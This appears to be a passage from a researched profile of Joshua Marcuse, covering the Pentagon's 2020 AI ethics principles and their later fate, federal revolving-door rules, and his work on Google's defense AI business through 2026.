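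A human off switch works only if the system is slow enough for a person to notice a problem and intervene. For many military uses, such as defense against a fast attack, that slowness would defeat the purpose of using AI. But without a switch, a malfunctioning system could keep attacking, or two opposing systems could escalate faster than their commanders could follow, in what the white paper calls a "flash war". The board took as a model the automatic circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges in a crash. It suggested limits on the force a system may use and separate authorizations for different operations.

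The members settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" and then approved the principles unanimously. Allowing either human or automated shutdown resolved the dispute, but it also means that a weapon no human could stop would comply if it could stop itself.

Outside reaction was favorable but cautious. Brookings noted that the recommendations were not binding. It called another of the board's proposals, to sort military AI by its ethical, safety and legal risks, one of its most consequential. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) called the principles a milestone and said the harder work of adopting and implementing them was just beginning.

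### Adoption

Mark Esper, who had succeeded Mattis as secretary of defense, approved the principles on February 24, 2020. He cites the decision as part of his record in a post on his website, *Fox Business with Neil Cavuto Discussing Artificial Intelligence*.

The adopted text is firmer in one way, because the department wrote "will" where the board had written "should". But several of the promises are weaker. Personnel are no longer expressly responsible for outcomes, which CNAS had identified as the most important part of that principle. The department's promise to "minimize" bias is perhaps more honest than the board's "avoid", since no engineer can remove all bias from a system. On the off switch, the department returned to something close to the draft that the board's members had amended. The adopted principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system but does not say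 whether a person or a machine should do it.

### The principles in late 2026

The principles are still Pentagon policy, although the Department of Defense's current leaders rarely mention them. They are most firmly established in Directive 3000.09, which Marcuse had not expected the board to change. The department reissued it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to the department's announcement, the new version requires AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles. The directive kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still did not forbid autonomous weapons, as Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out.

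Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" in an AI strategy memorandum dated January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under the memorandum, models must be free of "ideological 'tuning'" and of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Hegseth also ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with it. The memorandum neither names nor rescinds the 2020 principles, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called them "conspicuously absent".

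The memorandum treats military AI as a race and states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Marcuse had also warned about the danger of waiting, but he also called for limits that would win engineers' trust. Hegseth instead requires suppliers to give up limits of their own.

President Trump followed in June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and holds commanders accountable for its lawful use. These provisions overlap substantially with the responsible, reliable and governable principles. The memorandum's only counterpart to the equitable principle is a ban on embedding "ideological bias". Trump gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed by the end of September, and the January 2023 text remains the latest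 known version.

*Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is the best official evidence of where the principles stand. It still describes Responsible AI as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles". The auditors found the work behind schedule. Of the 64 efforts the department planned in 2022 to put responsible AI into practice, 29 were incomplete in April 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI.

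In November the parent office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, became the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The new name does not alter existing AI regulations, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). But the office also removed all but two of its officials' names from its website. When Vincent asked who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, Pentagon spokespersons did not answer directly.

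## Google and defense work, 2020 to 2026

In the spring of 2020 Marcuse left the Pentagon for Google. Protests by Google employees against Project Maven had prompted the ethics study. When he joined, the company's published principles ruled out work on weapons. Google has since dropped that pledge and become one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers, and Marcuse's job there has narrowed to defense.

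### Departure and succession

The Defense Innovation Board minutes still list Marcuse as executive director on March 5, 2020, when the board met in Austin. A handover was evidently under way, because Colleen Laughlin, the designated federal officer, also introduces herself as executive director in the transcript. Defense One reported Marcuse's next job in *Defense Innovation Board Director Moves to Google*. In *Joshua Marcuse Joins Google's Public Sector Business*, Rivers (2020) dates that report to the previous Friday, May 1. McCormick (2021), writing for the same trade site a year later, says he started at Google in March 2020. But on May 1 Defense One still described the move as upcoming, so March is more likely the month he left the board.

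Laughlin succeeded Marcuse. Cliffipedia's copy of his Wikipedia article names Marina Theodotou instead, but Theodotou took over from Laughlin in 2023, as Thropp (2023) reported that September. Thropp credits Laughlin with four years in the post, but that would mean she started before Marcuse left. She probably served about three and a half years.

Marcuse told Defense One that in his last job he had cared about "building the bridge between Washington and Silicon Valley". He thought the Pentagon had come to welcome technology companies over the previous two years, and that working with them would help give citizens "the government they deserve". These remarks fit what he had been saying since 2018, but they do not explain why he chose Google over its competitors.

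The same article wrongly says that Schmidt chaired Alphabet as well as the Defense Innovation Board. He had stepped down as Alphabet's chairman more than two years earlier, so Marcuse was not joining a company that his former chairman ran.

### The rules for leaving government

The new job involved Google's sales to the Pentagon, and Defense One expected Marcuse to lead some of the company's defense work. Federal law allows an official to make such a move. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws* (2012), the law mostly restricts lobbying and similar contacts with current officials on a new employer's behalf. Stricter rules apply to a few groups, such as officials who award contracts.

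Before leaving government, an official who is negotiating for a job must step back from government matters that affect the possible employer. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* includes this requirement among the main federal ethics rules. The U.S. Code (2011) permanently bars former officials from trying to influence the government for someone else on a matter that involved specific parties and in which they took a personal and substantial part. The ban lasts two years if such a matter merely fell under their official responsibility.

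Both bans cover matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract or a lawsuit. Most of the Defense Innovation Board's advice would fall outside them because it concerned general policy, on subjects such as hiring or the use of cloud computing, which usually does not involve specific parties. The bans would cover the JEDI cloud contract for anyone who had worked on it, but Marcuse has no documented role in it.

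Since December 2017, section 1045 of the defense authorization act for 2018 has also barred senior officials, for a set period after they leave office, from lobbying on Pentagon matters and from helping behind the scenes with other people's lobbying. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* put the threshold for civilians at $164,004 in base pay in 2018. Marcuse's pay is not known. If it was above the threshold, he could not at first have helped Google prepare to lobby the Pentagon; otherwise, he could have called former colleagues about new business as soon as he started.

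It is also unknown when he began talking to Google or which matters he recused himself from. Defense One mentioned no recusal terms or complaints about him, but its short article on his new job might have left them out.

There is a good case for allowing these moves. People who have worked on both sides can help the Pentagon understand technology companies, which was the board's purpose. The department would also find it harder to recruit technical staff if a few years of service kept them from working in industry afterward. The objection is that a former official knows who makes the decisions and what they want, which gives his employer an advantage over competitors. An official who hopes for such a job may also treat the company leniently while still in government. In Marcuse's case, the board had spent four years urging the Pentagon to buy more of what Google sells. But Amazon and Microsoft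 sold the same services, and Google had pulled out of the largest cloud competition of that period.

### Posts at Google

Marcuse joined Google as head of strategy and innovation for global public sector, a job that covered US federal agencies, state and local governments, and other countries. According to the 2021 NDIA biography, he led a team that worked with governments on public health, "smart cities" and cyber defense. StateScoop's sponsored item *Google Cloud exec on the promise of virtualization for government* (September 2020) gives him a different title, head of global strategic business executives. It is about how governments could use online work to recruit from a wider pool and shorten waits for public services. On MITRE's *Building Trust in Government Podcast*, he discussed how to encourage innovation in federal agencies.

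In June 2022 Google put its US government business into a new subsidiary, Google Public Sector. Marcuse told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that week that it would be "a new dedicated division of Alphabet" for serving government. Google Public Sector's chief executive, Karen Dahut, introduced its board of directors in May 2023. In *Google Public Sector announces Board of Directors*, Dahut (2023) describes the unit's customers as federal, state and local governments and educational institutions.

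Marcuse then became director of strategic initiatives in Dahut's office. According to his Council on Foreign Relations biography, he was the lead for the subsidiary's board, long-range planning, the search for new technology, and "Responsible AI". The biography probably dates from 2023 or later, since it mentions that board. He had also led business development teams in the United States and abroad. The responsible AI role seems to continue his work on the Pentagon's ethics principles, but neither this biography nor the similar one from CSIS describes what he did in the role or states whether he could stop a project.

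His most recent title, director of defense strategy and growth, appears on an undated CNAS page and on Google's speaker page, neither of which describes the duties. He had taken up defense strategy by mid-2026, but the change of title may not mean a complete change of role. Google Cloud's *Google Defense Roadshow*, the program for an event in Washington on August 5, 2026, lists him as "Director, Strategic Initiatives - Defense".

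### Google's weapons policy and Pentagon contracts

Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons work and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but allowed other military work. In November 2019 Kent Walker, a Google vice president, said the company was eager for more defense contracts that fitted the principles. Office software and data storage fitted them easily. By May 2023 the Army had chosen Google Workspace, the company's email and document software, for 250,000 active-duty enlisted soldiers. In April 2024 Google Public Sector received authority to operate at the top-secret level, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elevating government security with AI* (2024).

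Google removed its explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website in February 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Later that year, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, according to the marketing blog Winsome Marketing.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. The Pentagon next added agents, programs that carry out tasks independently once a user sets them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said they would be available to a workforce of three million, starting on unclassified networks "because that's where most of the users are" (Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). Users had built more than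 100,000 agents by late April, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

In June, Hegseth said that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and entered 77 million prompts. That averages about 59 prompts per person in half a year, or two or three a week, so many of them must have used it only occasionally.

A separate agreement, which became public in late April 2026, extended Google's models to classified work. It reportedly allows their use for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* compares the wording to that of Pentagon deals with OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI that March, and of later ones with Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. In January, Hegseth had ordered such language for all AI contracts.

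Google said it still agreed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, replied that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google's position is also much weaker than the 2018 pledge, because it accepts autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight. The Pentagon's directive on those weapons uses the same undefined word.

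The best argument for the Pentagon's terms is that a government answerable to voters, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on military force. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) quotes a defense official making a version of this argument, saying the department "should be the entity dictating lawful use and safeguards". The argument depends on how well the department judges what is lawful. The same article reports that the administration had replaced several of the military's top lawyers and cut back the inspector general's office, which would otherwise check those judgments.

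More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse the classified deal, far fewer than had signed the letter against Project Maven. In June a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*), but the company kept the contracts.

No source reports that Marcuse helped negotiate any of these agreements or revise the principles, but he has publicly promoted the unclassified platform.

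### Marcuse on GenAI.mil

Marcuse's fullest recent remarks are in *GenAI.mil*, a sponsored article from mid-2026 on the website of AFCEA, a military communications association. The article promotes Google's product and quotes two people from Google Public Sector, Marcuse and Jonathan Hudgins, who is also an Air Force reserve officer.

Marcuse mainly argues that AI can take over dull, repetitive work and leave people to "do what humans do best", such as exercising judgment. Hudgins estimates that administrative tasks take two or three hours of a service member's day. Neither gives a measurement of the time saved, and the number of prompts is not a substitute, because checking a draft may take a user as long as it would have taken to write it.

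Marcuse also describes work that people could not do unaided, such as combining satellite images, maps and intercepted signals to find a pilot "floating in the ocean". That is a better military argument than faster paperwork. But such intelligence is usually classified, and GenAI.mil was certified only for unclassified data, so the example reflects Google's hopes more than the platform's use at the time.

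He presents the speed of new releases as an achievement. Military users once waited months for a new commercial model, then weeks, and received Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day of its public release. Same-day release removes the kind of delay he had criticized in 2018, but it also means any military testing has to happen before the public release. Defense users had several weeks to try a preview of an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the article does not describe a similar trial for 3.5 Flash. Hudgins says only that every new capability goes through rigorous testing.

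Marcuse identifies a risk in agents that interact with one another. Different commands may build agents that later need to exchange information or requests, and he says this will require common protocols and a way to keep the agents steerable toward human intent. The concern is sensible and close to the board's "governable" principle, but he does not say who should be able to stop such a system. He is not known to have commented publicly on the 2025 change to Google's principles or on the classified agreement.

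The program for the August roadshow lists Marcuse as the moderator of a panel on GenAI.mil. The planned speakers included Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer. An undated speaker list from the events company GovExec also lists him as a moderator, alongside the heads of national security work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

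### Outside advisory posts

Marcuse has held many advisory posts while at Google. Most appear in three undated biographies written while he was director of strategic initiatives, so they date from after June 2022. All three connect him with Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, and with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded. He and Schmidt evidently kept working together after their time at the Defense Innovation Board.

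Marcuse's Council on Foreign Relations and CSIS biographies list him as a member of the advisory board of CapitalG, Alphabet's growth investment fund, and as an adviser to Bessemer Venture Partners (on its defense advisory board, according to CSIS). The Council's biography also lists America's Frontier Fund, which invests in strategic technology, and Aalyria, a communications company that came out of Google. CapitalG's biography also lists the Silicon Valley Defense Group. He was an adjunct fellow at the Federation of American Scientists while he held his first Google title.

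None of these biographies says whether the posts were paid or when they began. The shorter, later one from CNAS omits them, so he may have given some up. CSIS says he advised "several defense start-ups and investment firms". These roles deserve the most attention because such companies may want to sell to the same Pentagon offices as Google, as its partners or competitors. How he and Google handled any conflict of interest is not public.

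### The end of the Defense Innovation Board

On January 29, 2026, Hegseth approved the merger of the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board, a roughly 70-year-old panel that mostly wrote technical reports. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presents the change as an end to "indecisive overlapping groups" that delayed results for the military.

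The Department of War later announced a second round of appointments, which brought the new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board to 33 members. They include neither Marcuse nor any of the 12 members who took part in the March 2020 meeting. The board's first assignments from Congress concern a missile test site at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. It will also study how the department delivers software, the subject of the old board's longest study. The Pentagon did not reply when Defense One asked whether the new board would meet in public, as the Defense Innovation Board had, or in private, like the Defense Science Board.
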